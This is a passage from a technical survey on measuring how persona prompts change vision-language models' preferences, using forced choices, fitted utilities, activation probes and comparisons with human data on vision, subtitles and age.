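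Calibration can correct a judge that is too generous or too strict. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) compares a judge's scores with human scores for a sample of answers, then uses that comparison to convert the judge's other scores to the human scale, separately for each criterion. This would bring Gemini's 4.01 and GPT-4o's 1.95 closer together, but it wouldn't settle which form of persona worked best, because a simple conversion leaves each judge's ranking unchanged.

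High scores on these criteria would also be poor evidence of a preference. A judge that knows the persona is a chef from Paris rewards answers that sound like one, which is what the prompt asked for. To learn whether a pet-owner persona brings out benevolence, a researcher would do better to hide the persona from the judge, mask the words about pets and ask only whether each reason shows concern for somebody's welfare. People who don't know which prompt produced which reason should also score a sample, so that the researcher can tell whether the judge is reliable on that question.

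## Measuring preference by repeated choices and internal activity

When a VLM has to choose between two pictures, the choice is the measurement, so nobody needs to judge the answer. One choice shows little, but a few hundred choices among the same pictures have two advantages over asking the model whether it likes each picture. A general tendency to say "yes" can't affect them, and because they can contradict one another, a researcher can check whether the model has a consistent order of preference.

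### How a forced choice removes the tendency to say yes

A simple formula for yes-or-no answers gives each picture $x$ a utility $U(x)$, a number that is higher the more the model favours that picture. Another number, $b$, stands for the model's general readiness to say yes:

$$P(\text{yes to }x)=\sigma(U(x)+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%. If a persona raises $b$ from 0 to 1, the yes-rate for a picture with a utility of 0 goes from 50% to 73%, although the model's order of preference hasn't changed. In a forced choice, $b$ applies to both pictures and drops out:

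$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\sigma\big((U(x)+b)-(U(y)+b)\big)=\sigma\big(U(x)-U(y)\big)$$

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model from statistics to describe how VLMs choose between photographs. In this model, the probability of choosing one photograph over another depends only on the difference in their utilities. If the difference is 1, the VLM picks the photograph with the higher utility 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time.

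Forced choices cancel out any change that affects all pictures equally, so they would not reveal whether a pet-owner persona made the model like every picture more. A model with no preference may also pick whichever picture comes first.

### From pairs to utilities

A full measurement has six steps:

1. Pair the pictures. Forty pictures make 780 pairs and 200 make 19,900, so with a large set the researcher would use only a sample of the pairs.
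2. Show each pair in both orders, with the same question each time, such as "Which picture do you prefer? Answer A or B."
3. Repeat each order about ten times at a temperature above zero, so that the answers can show how strong a preference is.
4. Set aside a fifth of the pairs and fit utilities to the rest. The software searches for the numbers that make the observed choices most probable.
5. Use those utilities to predict the choices in the pairs set aside.
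6. Do all of this with and without the persona, using the same pairs and settings, and compare the two sets of utilities.

With 40 pictures, this takes 15,600 answers for each condition.

Studies differ in how they handle the two orders. In *Utility Engineering*, a study of text-only choices, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) pool the answers from both orders, so a model that always picks option A looks indifferent between all options. Gilg and colleagues draw one order at random for each pair when they fit utilities. The effect of position then averages out over many pairs but remains in each comparison.

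Cherep and colleagues call a pair inconsistent if the model's choice changes with the order, and they leave such pairs out of their main results, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose a model picks the dog-washing picture over the sports car 60% of the time in either order, and the two choices are independent. It will pick the washing picture both times in 36% of cases and the car both times in 16%, so the washing picture is chosen in 69% of the consistent pairs. For comparing personas, it is safer to pool the answers from both orders, if the researcher also reports how often the two orders disagree. Without that rate, a persona that makes the model choose by position more often would look like one that weakens its preferences.

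### A three-picture example

In this invented example, a model makes 100 choices for each pair, 50 in each order. The researcher fits utilities to the two pairs that include the car and keeps the last pair for testing.

| Comparison | No persona | Pet owner |
|---|---|---|
| Washing the stray over the sports car | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Nurse over the sports car | 55 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Washing the stray over the nurse (set aside) | 56 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

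Turning the formula round gives the difference in utility from the choices:

$$U(x)-U(y)=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With the car's utility set to 0, the washing picture has a utility of $\ln(60/40)=0.41$ without the persona and $\ln(80/20)=1.39$ with it. The nurse picture's utility rises from 0.20 to 0.71 with the persona.

We can use these numbers to predict the choices for the pair set aside. With the pet owner persona, the utility of the washing picture exceeds that of the nurse picture by $1.39-0.71=0.68$, so the model should pick the washing picture about 66 times in 100. It picks it 65 times. Without the persona, the predicted count is 55 and the actual count is 56. If the model with the pet owner persona had picked the nurse picture over the washing picture in 60 of 100 choices, no single set of utilities would have fitted all three pairs well.

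The nurse picture matters most for the claim about benevolence. Its win rate against the car rises by 12 points, but the standard error is nearly 7, so the rise could be due to chance. The washing picture's rise of 20 points is clearer, but the dog may explain it. More repeats would make both figures more precise, though only for these three pictures.

Utilities also have no natural zero. The example sets the car at 0 in both conditions, so the nurse picture seems to gain 0.51. But the choices would be the same if the nurse picture's utility had not changed and the car's had fallen by 0.51. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to include pictures that the persona shouldn't affect, such as those the raters marked as showing none of the ten values. The researcher can then measure every other picture's utility relative to the average for these pictures.

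It also helps to write down in advance what the persona should do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for decisions about money and the environment. Each of its 24 persona prompts expresses a chosen combination of weights on the persona's own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. A control condition has no persona. The researchers can then compare the intended priorities with those they infer from the model's choices. For pictures, the equivalent would be a list of the values that each persona should raise or lower.

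### What consistent choices show

A cycle is a useful sign of inconsistency. For example, a model might prefer the washing picture to the car, the car to the nurse, and the nurse to the washing picture. If the model chose at random, a quarter of all groups of three pictures would form a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles in the choices of 23 language models among 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot. Cycles became rarer as models grew larger, and made up less than 1% of sampled groups in the largest. The researchers fitted utilities with a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which an option's utility varies from one choice to the next, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

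$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(d/s),\qquad d=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic function above. The fitted utilities predicted test choices more accurately for larger models. They also partly predicted answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

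Mazeika and colleagues also used personas. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to its choices among 150 policy proposals. They plotted the resulting profiles alongside those of ordinary language models, and the politicians' profiles differed mainly between left and right. A persona prompt can therefore produce a whole ordering of options in text that can follow a familiar political pattern.

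Consistency rules out random answers, but it doesn't show that the model is choosing by values. A model that always picked the brighter picture, or the one with more dogs, would never produce a cycle, and its utilities would predict its choice in every held-out pair. The pictures researchers use therefore matter as much here as they do for yes-or-no questions.

### Choices between photographs

Cherep and colleagues show that appearance can strongly affect a VLM's choices. They took 100 pictures for each of four tasks, which were choosing a product, a house, a job candidate and a hotel. They then used an image-editing model to make each picture more appealing while trying to keep the product, building or person the same. Three methods improved the edits further over repeated rounds, in which Gemini 3 Flash chose between versions and explained what would have changed its choice.

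Nine VLMs then chose between original, once-edited and fully optimised pictures, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won, averaged over the four tasks, for the researchers' own optimisation method. If editing had no effect, every figure would be 50%.

| Who chose | Original | Edited once | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
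| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 54.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| People | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

The edits worked on all nine models, although only Gemini 3 Flash had guided them. They worked about as well on people in an experiment with 64 participants. A program that summarised the edits found warm lighting, plants and luxury furniture in the hotel pictures, evening skies in the house pictures, and business suits and offices in the pictures of candidates.

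Some of these choices may be sensible, since the edited houses had gained patios, pools and outdoor kitchens, which a buyer has good reason to prefer. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance is unclear in places. Human raters could still usually match an edited picture to its original, and both raters failed on only 11 of the 400 pairs.

Lighting and background can change a VLM's choices a great deal, which matters for persona tests. If the same pairs appear with and without the persona, a constant preference for warm light largely cancels out. It is still a problem if the persona changes that preference, or if a picture already wins nearly every comparison, so its win rate can't rise much. Cherep and colleagues also tried editing both pictures in a pair to remove visual differences. Three rounds of this brought the choices closer to 50%, but some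 of the optimised picture's features ended up in the original. A researcher who equalised benevolence and power pictures this way would have to check that they still represented the right values.

The study gave each task one fixed persona, such as "You are a travel agent deciding between two hotel options for a client." The pictures changed along with the role, so a comparison between hotels and houses can't isolate the role's effect. The question also concerned what to recommend to somebody else, which may differ from what the persona would choose for itself. *Persona Lenses* varies the persona while keeping the picture the same, but it measures simulated gaze. A study could easily combine the two designs by keeping the hotel pairs and changing only the person who is choosing.

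### Reading preferences from internal activity

Two models can make the same choice for different reasons, and their internal activity may help tell those reasons apart. Gilg and colleagues investigated this with 6,000 text tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They gave the models two tasks at a time, had them choose one to complete, and fitted a utility to each task as Mazeika and colleagues had done.

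They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the numbers inside the network:

$$\hat\mu=w\cdot x+b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations (the network's internal numbers) at one layer. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this list has 5,376 entries. The list $w$ gives each entry a weight, and $b$ is a constant. Gilg and colleagues took the Gemma activations at the marker that closes the user's message, after the model has processed the whole task. They used 4,000 tasks to find the weights, 1,000 to tune the method, and the last 1,000 for testing.

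On tasks it had not seen, the probe's predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at about 0.87, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation. The correlation was still 0.83 when the test tasks came from a topic missing from the training data. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the two correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. A similar probe did worse when trained on the output of a separate model that represents the content of texts. The original probe therefore seems to pick up more than what a task is about.

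### How the personas reordered the tasks

Gilg and colleagues repeated the measurement on Gemma with six personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an "evil" character, and an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences. The correlation between each persona's utilities and the default assistant's ranged from −0.15 to 0.45. The personas therefore changed the preference order far more than the neutral line "You are a helpful assistant." did.

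The rankings mostly made sense, so a low correlation probably doesn't mean that a persona chose erratically. For example, the mathematician's least favourite tasks included writing a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends.

This is less surprising because the prompts name the personas' tastes. The mathematician's prompt describes a love of proofs and an impatience with creative writing, and the evil persona's prompt lists the kinds of harm it enjoys. A pet owner's biography gives the model much less information about tastes. In a test closer to a biography, the researchers kept nine sentences about a person fixed and changed a tenth, for example from a fascination with talks about AI to boredom with them. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe's score changed more for the matching task than for any of the other 49. The score responded precisely to the changed sentence, but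 that sentence still named the taste.

The evil persona helps test what the probe detects because its utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The researchers ran Gemma with the evil prompt, recorded its activations and applied the probe they had trained on the assistant, unchanged. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at 0.24. If the probe detected only what the assistant would prefer, that correlation should have been about −0.15, or closer to zero because the probe is imperfect.

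Part of what the probe detects must therefore follow the active persona, but only a small part, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The pattern across all seven personas is more convincing. The researchers trained a probe on each persona, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the tested persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44, although the predictions also leaned towards the training persona.

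Gilg and colleagues also compared harmful and harmless answers. The assistant-trained probe scored harmless answers higher under the assistant persona and harmful answers higher under the evil persona. The text-content probe scored harmless answers higher under both personas. The assistant-trained probe's scores clearly reversed only in Gemma, while in Qwen the gap between them narrowed.

The prompts about mathematics and cheese provide evidence against the idea that the probe measures obedience to the persona prompt. On tasks that set the two tastes against each other, changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

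Strengthening or weakening the probe's pattern of activity in Gemma shifted the model's choices accordingly under every persona tested. Removing the pattern changed only 1% to 2% of choices, so the model can evidently choose without it.

The sharing between personas may not extend to personas that come from training. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen, a probe from the default assistant correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the reverse test gave 0.05. But in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe transferred to 11 trained characters. Differences in model size or training details could explain these results.

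These results are good evidence that prompted personas can systematically reorder a model's choices, and that in Gemma the personas share some of the internal information behind those choices. But all the options were text tasks, so choices between pictures need to be tested separately.

### Repeating the test with pictures

In *What Do Vision–Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) come closer to the question for images. They analyse how aesthetic information passes through the layers of different VLMs, to help model individual people's tastes. This differs from probing the model's own choices, because a layer could contain enough information to predict which photographs a person finds beautiful without affecting which ones the VLM chooses.

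Gemma-3-27B also accepts images, so a researcher could repeat Gilg and colleagues' experiment on the same model. The researcher would fit utilities to forced choices between pictures without a persona, train a probe on the activations for each picture, and apply it to activations recorded with the pet-owner text. A probe on the picture's own tokens could not detect the persona's effect if the picture came before the persona text. The marker at the end of the message follows both, so its activations can reflect both.

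A second probe, trained on the output of the image encoder, would show how well content alone predicts the choices. The encoder's output for a picture is identical under every persona, so this probe's score for that picture is too. The experiment would need far more pictures than a comparison of yes-rates. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to find the weights for a list of 5,376 numbers, and a probe trained on 200 pictures could easily fit quirks of those pictures.

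The pet owner would be a harder test of the probe than the evil persona. Its utilities would probably stay close to the assistant's, and if they correlated at 0.9, the probe would have to exceed 0.9 to show that it followed the persona. Gemma's probe reached only 0.87 on the assistant's own tasks. An ambitious dealmaker who prefers the trophy and the sports car would make a difference easier to detect.

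## Checking persona answers against real people

Forced choices, fitted utilities and probes all compare a model with itself. They can show that a pet-owner prompt makes a VLM favour the picture of the nurse, but not that real pet owners favour it too. The claim that persona prompts evoke preferences doesn't require the model to match real people. If the model picks the nurse consistently with the persona text and less often without it, it has a preference under that condition, even if pet owners would pick the sports car. But if a designer wants the persona to stand in for pet owners, the prompt has to shift the model's answers in the same way that real pet owners' answers differ from other people's.

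### How to compare a persona with people

In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen compared personas with the recorded results of people with low vision, colour blindness or hearing loss, among others. His main models were Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol (Gemini, Opus and Sol for short). To compare the size of a change in the model with the size of the change in people, he used a relative effect:

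$$R=\frac{\Delta_M}{\Delta_H}$$

$\Delta_H$ is the difference in people's average score between two conditions, and $\Delta_M$ is the same difference for the model. In an invented example, people without pets like 50% of a set of dog pictures and pet owners like 70%, so $\Delta_H$ is 20 points. If the model's yes-rate is 50% as a person without pets and 80% as a pet owner, $\Delta_M$ is 30 points and $R=\Delta_M/\Delta_H=1.5$. The model's difference is in the right direction but 50% larger than people's. Chen counts an effect as equal in size to people's only if the 90% confidence interval of $R$ lies between 0.80 and 1.25, and as absent only if the interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20.

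A persona can also bring a model's answers closer to real people's just because its text contains a useful fact. Chen therefore compared each persona with a control rule that used only the persona's stated facts, without a persona prompt. For a pet owner, the rule could be "say yes to every picture with a pet, and otherwise answer as the model does without a persona". If the persona predicts real pet owners' answers no better than this rule, a researcher could use the rule instead.

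### Reading and colour vision

For the reading test, Chen used published measurements of 56 people with low vision. These include each person's letter-chart acuity (the smallest letter they can identify on an eye chart) and reading limit (the smallest print in which they can read sentences). The two often differ. For example, someone with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, may identify single letters but fail to read sentences printed at the same size.

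The persona text gave a reader's acuity, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. The model then had to copy 24 sentences as that reader. The prompt gave a different print size for each sentence, but the picture always showed the sentence large enough for the model to read, so only the persona could cause a failure. The control rule set the reading limit equal to the letter-chart acuity. Its prediction differed from the true limit by 0.15 logMAR on average, or one and a half lines on an eye chart.

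The three models copied every sentence when they had no persona, but stopped at or near the stated acuity when given one. Gemini stopped within one chart line of it for 50 of the 56 readers. Even with the persona, Gemini and Opus predicted the readers slightly worse than the rule did, and Sol only matched it.

Some readers' limits differ from their acuity. The models' departures from the stated acuity had a correlation of at most 0.20 with the readers' own departures. A linear regression on the same three facts reached 0.38, so the persona text did contain some information about these departures. The comparison slightly favors the regression, because it was fitted to the other 55 readers. With so few readers, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value above 0.4.

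In the colour test, a viewer puts 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Red-blind, green-blind and blue-blind people each make characteristic mistakes. Chen gave each model 20 arrangements for each type of colour blindness and counted how often its order showed the right kind of mistake. Submitting the textbook order for each type, without using a model, scores 60 out of 60. With personas, Opus scored 44, Gemini 37 and Sol 13. Opus and Gemini were both right on all 20 green-blind arrangements, but Opus was right on only seven of the red-blind ones and Gemini on two. They usually gave the green-blind order instead.

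This is still more than earlier models managed. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods for Color Vision Deficiencies* (2025) reports that models defaulted to normal colour perception even when given extra descriptions or visual examples. When Chen recoloured the caps to match what each type of viewer sees and left out the persona, his three models scored 54 to 59.

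### Describing blur and showing it

The blur test separates the effect of describing poor vision from the effect of blurring the image. Four people with normal vision had named objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. Each of 14 models saw either the blurred photograph or the clear one with a persona whose stated acuity matched the blur. At the strongest level (an acuity of 20/940), people could only guess, but models given the persona still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. Blurring the photograph lowered every model's accuracy, and seven models' accuracy fell as much as people's did.

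The order of the prompt doesn't explain this failure. Chen put the persona before the image when he examined the internal activity of three open models, so the persona could influence the image tokens. He could still read the object from the hidden states as easily as without the persona. In four open models, the probability of the correct answer also stayed at 0.94 to 0.95 with the persona, while strongly blurring the photograph lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.10.

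A persona could have worked without changing what the model sees, if the model gave wrong answers on purpose. The three main models had the knowledge to do so. When Chen asked them to estimate how accurately people with each acuity would name the objects, their estimates showed 80% to 98% of the real loss in accuracy. In the reading test, the model could compare the stated acuity with a print size in the prompt, but the blur test included no such number.

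These results are weak evidence about preferences. Someone who can't make out a blurred dog lacks information, and a prompt can't easily take information away from a model. A pet-owner persona doesn't require taking any away, because pet owners and people without pets see the same dog.

### A persona that brought answers closer to people's

Visual illusions gave one result in the opposite direction. The human data came from 256 people who answered questions such as which of two lines is longer. Chen measured an illusion's effect as the error rate when the surroundings mislead minus the error rate when they help. Without a persona, Gemini showed 20% of the human effect. With the persona of a young adult, it showed 84%, and its errors fell on many of the same images that mislead people (correlation 0.52).

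With the persona, Gemini probably used what it had learned about illusions. Its estimates of how many adults would choose each option showed 85% of the human effect, almost exactly what the persona produced. The same persona barely changed the answers of Opus and Sol, although their estimates also showed most of the human effect. A persona can make a model answer more like people in general, but Gemini's age personas did not reproduce the measured differences between age groups.

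A model can also match people on average for a different reason. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. The effect on Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 99% of the effect on people. But only outward-pointing fins misled the model, apparently because it counted part of each fin as part of the line, whereas people are misled by inward-pointing fins too.

### Subtitle preferences

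Chen's subtitle tests bear more directly on preference, because viewers said which subtitles they liked better. Each task had 88 to 94 human participants. They came from five groups: deaf people, hard-of-hearing people, and hearing native speakers of English, Polish or Spanish. Chen made a persona for each viewer from their language, age, gender, level of English and hearing. The control was the same model without a persona.

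In one task, viewers chose between two line breaks for each of 30 subtitles. One break kept a phrase together and the other split it. People chose the break that kept the phrase together 72% of the time, but individual rates ranged from 23% for one viewer to 100% for others. These differences were stable, since a viewer's rate in one half of the task predicted their rate in the other half (a reliability of 0.88).

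The personas' choices varied much less than people's. The standard deviation was 8 to 20 times smaller, and for Opus it was zero because every persona chose the well-split subtitle every time. Adding the persona changed how often the model agreed with the matching viewer by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Agreement alone would be a poor test of a stand-in. Suppose a viewer chooses the well-split subtitle 72% of the time, and a simulated viewer does so at the same rate but independently. They will agree on

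$$0.72^2+0.28^2\approx 0.60$$

or about 60% of the subtitles. A model that always chooses the well-split subtitle will agree on 72%, although it reproduces none of the viewer's variation. A study that reports only agreement would therefore prefer the uniform model, which is why the spread needs a separate check.

Differences between groups also disappeared in the persona answers. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 English viewers. Every persona preferred two lines, so the 48-point difference between the groups fell to zero. A researcher who had tested only deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers would have found perfect agreement and might have credited the persona, even though the models also preferred two lines without one.

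Chen examined 33 such group comparisons across the subtitle tasks. For each model, he dropped 11 in which the model didn't react to the feature being tested, such as subtitle speed, even without a persona. The groups of real viewers differed clearly in seven of the remaining 22, and no persona reproduced any of those differences. Each group had only 9 to 27 viewers, and Opus and Sol received still frames instead of video. But Gemini, which received the video with sound, did no better.

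### Why ten choices helped and the persona text didn't

In another test, Chen gave the models ten of a viewer's line-break choices and had them predict the other 20. Their predictions now matched the viewer's choices 72% to 76% of the time, about as often as a simple predictor based on the same ten choices (74%). Gemini and Opus also reproduced the spread in the human choices. The models did equally well with the examples alone, and worse with only the persona text.

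The persona text didn't help because age, language and hearing did not predict which viewers cared about line breaks. Even a perfect simulator could not have used these traits to tell viewers apart. At most, it could have shown that people vary. Ten choices are direct evidence of a viewer's taste. Someone who picked the well-split subtitle in three of ten cases will probably pick it rarely in the next 20. The gain in agreement was small, though, since always choosing the well-split subtitle would also have agreed with viewers about 72% of the time. The recovered spread is stronger evidence that the examples helped.

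Examples alone did not help in an earlier experiment on low vision. Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Not There Yet*, had 40 people with low vision describe up to 25 pictures and answer multiple-choice questions about objects, colours and numbers of things. They then had GPT-4o answer as each participant, with different amounts of information in the prompt:

| Information about the participant | Agreement with the participant |
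|---|---|
| Unspecified visual impairment | 0.59 |
| Diagnosis or description of the person's vision | 0.59 |
| Example answers only | 0.59 |
| Description and example answers (best versions) | 0.70 |

Most of the disagreement probably came from GPT-4o seeing better than the participants. With only the minimal prompt, it answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with about 60% for participants. A simulated blind participant that always answered "I can't tell" agreed with the real participants 35% of the time, which suggests that they often gave that answer.

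Examples may have sufficed only for the subtitles because the ten subtitle choices all answer the same question, so they show the viewer's rate directly. What someone could make out in a photograph of a living room is weaker evidence of whether they can count the people in a market, and a description of their sight could help connect the two. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models.

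An example may also reveal the answer. In Chen's reading test, an example showing one print size the person could read and one that was too small reduced the error, but no more than adjusting the stated acuity to fit between those two sizes did.

For a pet-owner persona, these results suggest collecting a few real choices from the person to be simulated. If liking the nurse picture depends on a trait that pet ownership doesn't predict, adding more detail about the person's dogs won't help.

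### Age personas and pleasant pictures

The human comparison closest to "Do you like this picture?" concerns age. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 VLMs rate how pleasant 900 photographs were, once without an age and once each as a young, middle-aged and older adult. They compared these ratings with those of people aged 18 to 74 from a public archive. The archive has 822 raters, each of whom rated either pleasantness or emotional arousal.

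Without an age in the prompt, the models' ratings had a median correlation of 0.89 with the average human ratings. When given age personas, 16 of the 17 models rated the same pictures as less pleasant as an older adult than as a young one. But the older people in the archive rated the pictures 0.11 points higher than the young people did on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

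The models and people disagreed most over 54 pictures that the archive marks as sensitive but that people find pleasant on average, most of them nude or erotic. The models rated these pictures 0.85 points lower when answering as older adults than as young adults, while older people rated them 0.44 points higher than young people did. Only 25 raters aged 60 or over contributed to the 0.44 figure, so its size is uncertain (95% interval 0.10 to 0.86), but the age differences for all 17 models fell below that interval.

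Ridoy and colleagues also compared the models' age differences with people's picture by picture, because an average could hide a persona's accuracy on individual pictures. They first removed the part that a picture's overall pleasantness could predict, since pleasantness alone correlated at 0.90 with the human age differences. The remaining correlations between models and people ranged from −0.03 to 0.09.

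The highest possible value was well below 1, because the human differences themselves contain random error. If the random error in the measured differences has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ and the measured differences vary by $\sigma^2_{\text{total}}$, a perfect persona can reach a correlation of only

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}}$$

For example, suppose 100 pet owners and 100 other people each answer yes or no for every picture, with yes-rates near 50%. The standard error of the difference for one picture is about 7 points. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the total variance is $50+25=75$ and the ceiling is $\sqrt{1-50/75}\approx0.58$. In the age study, the ceiling was 0.595, and the best model reached about 16% of it.

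The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Their age effects had an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs of models, which suggests they share a stereotype. Language about memory appeared in 32% of the older personas' descriptions and 4% of the young personas', and language about vulnerability was about twice as common in the older personas' descriptions. Ratings shifted in much the same way in the six models tested with a prompt that called the person retired but gave no age.

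Ridoy and colleagues also used each model's ratings, with and without the older persona, to predict the pleasantness ratings of people aged 60 and over. The persona increased the error in seven models and reduced it in none.

Human data helped to correct the direction of the age difference. With GPT-5.6-Luna-Pro, the researchers tried a method that retrieves human age differences for similar pictures before the model answers. On 600 new pictures, this method got the direction right in 85% of cases. A rule based only on people's average pleasantness rating for each picture got 94% right and made smaller errors. The rule can't be used on new pictures that people haven't rated, but it shows how little the model's knowledge of older people contributed.

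### Where a persona would look on a page

In *Persona Lenses*, Shin measured how much more of its viewing time a simulated reader gives to a section when the persona is passionate about the subject than when it is averse to it. He had no real people who matched the personas to compare this effect with.

Shin tried three ways of strengthening the effect, which he calls lenses:

- **Text lens:** the two-step prompt already described, which has the model write a note first.
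- **Pixel lens:** a separate image model finds the parts of the page that match the persona's interests and marks them, in red for liked subjects and grey for disliked ones.
- **Weight lens:** further training that rewards the model for long viewing times by the passionate persona and short ones by the averse persona.

The table gives the effect of the basic prompt and what the first two lenses added to it, in percentage points of viewing time. The models are versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 32 billion parameters.

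| Interest | Model | Basic prompt | Added by text lens | Added by pixel lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 4B | 7.6 | 28.8 | 1.3 |
| Sports | 32B | 29.6 | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| Fashion | 4B | 3.9 | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Fashion | 32B | 19.6 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Finance | 4B | 1.9 | 21.8 | 6.6 |
| Finance | 32B | 30.8 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The larger model separated the personas far better with the basic prompt. A newer commercial model, GPT-6.1-terra, also did so on a different set of pages, by 55.5 points for fashion and 42.0 for travel. But a larger effect isn't necessarily more accurate. In the age study, Ridoy and colleagues found that the older-adult shift was more than ten times as large in the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL as in the 8-billion-parameter version, but it didn't clearly match people any better.

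The first version of the weight lens raised the small model's effect on fashion, a subject that the training had not rewarded, from 6.6 to 60.4 points. But the model's eye paths shrank from 27 stops to between 7 and 13, and more than half of the averse persona's paths never stopped on the section. Requiring more natural paths reduced the fashion effect to 36.9 points, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter model's 36.6. Training can make the effect larger or smaller, so only data from real readers could show which size is right.

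The text lens seems to change mainly what the model writes. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the reported viewing time for fashion and travel by 18 to 19 points, while attention to those sections in the network's late layers rose by one point or less. Personas have a similar effect on written reasons. This might not matter to a designer who needs only the predicted viewing times, provided they are right, but the available human data can't show whether they are.

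No public eye-tracking dataset records viewers' interests in the form of personas. Shin could therefore compare the simulated paths only with those of viewers about whom he knew nothing. On web pages, the paths of two people had a similarity score of 0.427. The small model scored 0.134 with the basic prompt and 0.091 with the text lens, which widened the gap between personas but made the paths less like human ones. (The model often returned no path at all on these images, so the scores are rough.)

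Training the small model on human eye movements as well as its own persona paths raised the score to 0.433, and the persona effect remained. The model's paths then looked as human as another viewer's, but the differences between sports lovers and sports haters still came from simulated readers. For the relative effect, Shin could estimate $\Delta_M$ but not $\Delta_H$.

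## Whether a short session reveals a stable persona

One short session of yes-or-no answers can't show whether a persona persists, because that takes repeated tests. Even if a model given a pet-owner prompt matched real pet owners on one set of pictures, it might not match them on the next set, or later in the same conversation.

### What to change between measurements

A profile is stable if it recurs when something else changes. Each test below changes one thing.

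| Test | What the researcher changes | What a stable profile would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | Nothing but the random sampling | The output is reproducible |
| New images | The pictures that stand for each value | The profile isn't a quirk of a few pictures |
| New wording | The phrasing of the persona and the question | The profile doesn't hang on one phrasing |
| Longer conversation | The number of messages between the persona text and the question | The persona still has an effect after the topic changes |
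| Text for image | A description in place of the picture | The model responds to the content as well as the look |
| Action for answer | A choice with consequences in place of a statement | The preference affects what the model does |

Repeating the same prompt is the easiest test to pass, because a low temperature makes almost any leaning look firm. If the odds of a "yes" at temperature 1 are 0.60 to 0.40, the odds at temperature $T$ are

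$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.40}\right)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.1, these odds become $1.5^{10}\approx 58$ to 1, so the model outputs yes 98% of the time. The labels that da Silva and colleagues collected at that temperature were reproducible, but that doesn't make them accurate, and 50 nearly identical answers shouldn't be counted as separate observations of a trait.

Repeats at a higher temperature are more useful, because they give the chance variation against which to judge the other tests.

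To test whether a persona is stable, the researcher should measure a no-persona baseline for each set of pictures and check whether the persona's shift from that baseline recurs across sets. Raw profiles could look stable just because the model likes benevolence pictures even without a persona.

### Two profiles of the same model

Value-Spectrum includes an unplanned test of models on new images. The version of the paper used here asked models "Do you like the content of this image?" The main table scores eight models without a persona, and an appendix comparing pictures with descriptions scores some of them again on 500 randomly selected screenshots. Both the table and the appendix use 50 screenshots per value, and each score is the percentage of screenshots for which the model answered yes.

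| Value | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: main table | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: appendix | GPT-4o: main table | GPT-4o: appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 70 | 72 | 78 | 98 |
| Stimulation | 34 | 72 | 56 | 98 |
| Hedonism | 66 | 82 | 76 | 98 |
| Achievement | 60 | 80 | 86 | 94 |
| Power | 50 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Security | 58 | 76 | 78 | 90 |
| Conformity | 58 | 72 | 86 | 96 |
| Tradition | 66 | 64 | 68 | 92 |
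| Benevolence | 68 | 80 | 88 | 94 |
| Universalism | 70 | 66 | 90 | 94 |
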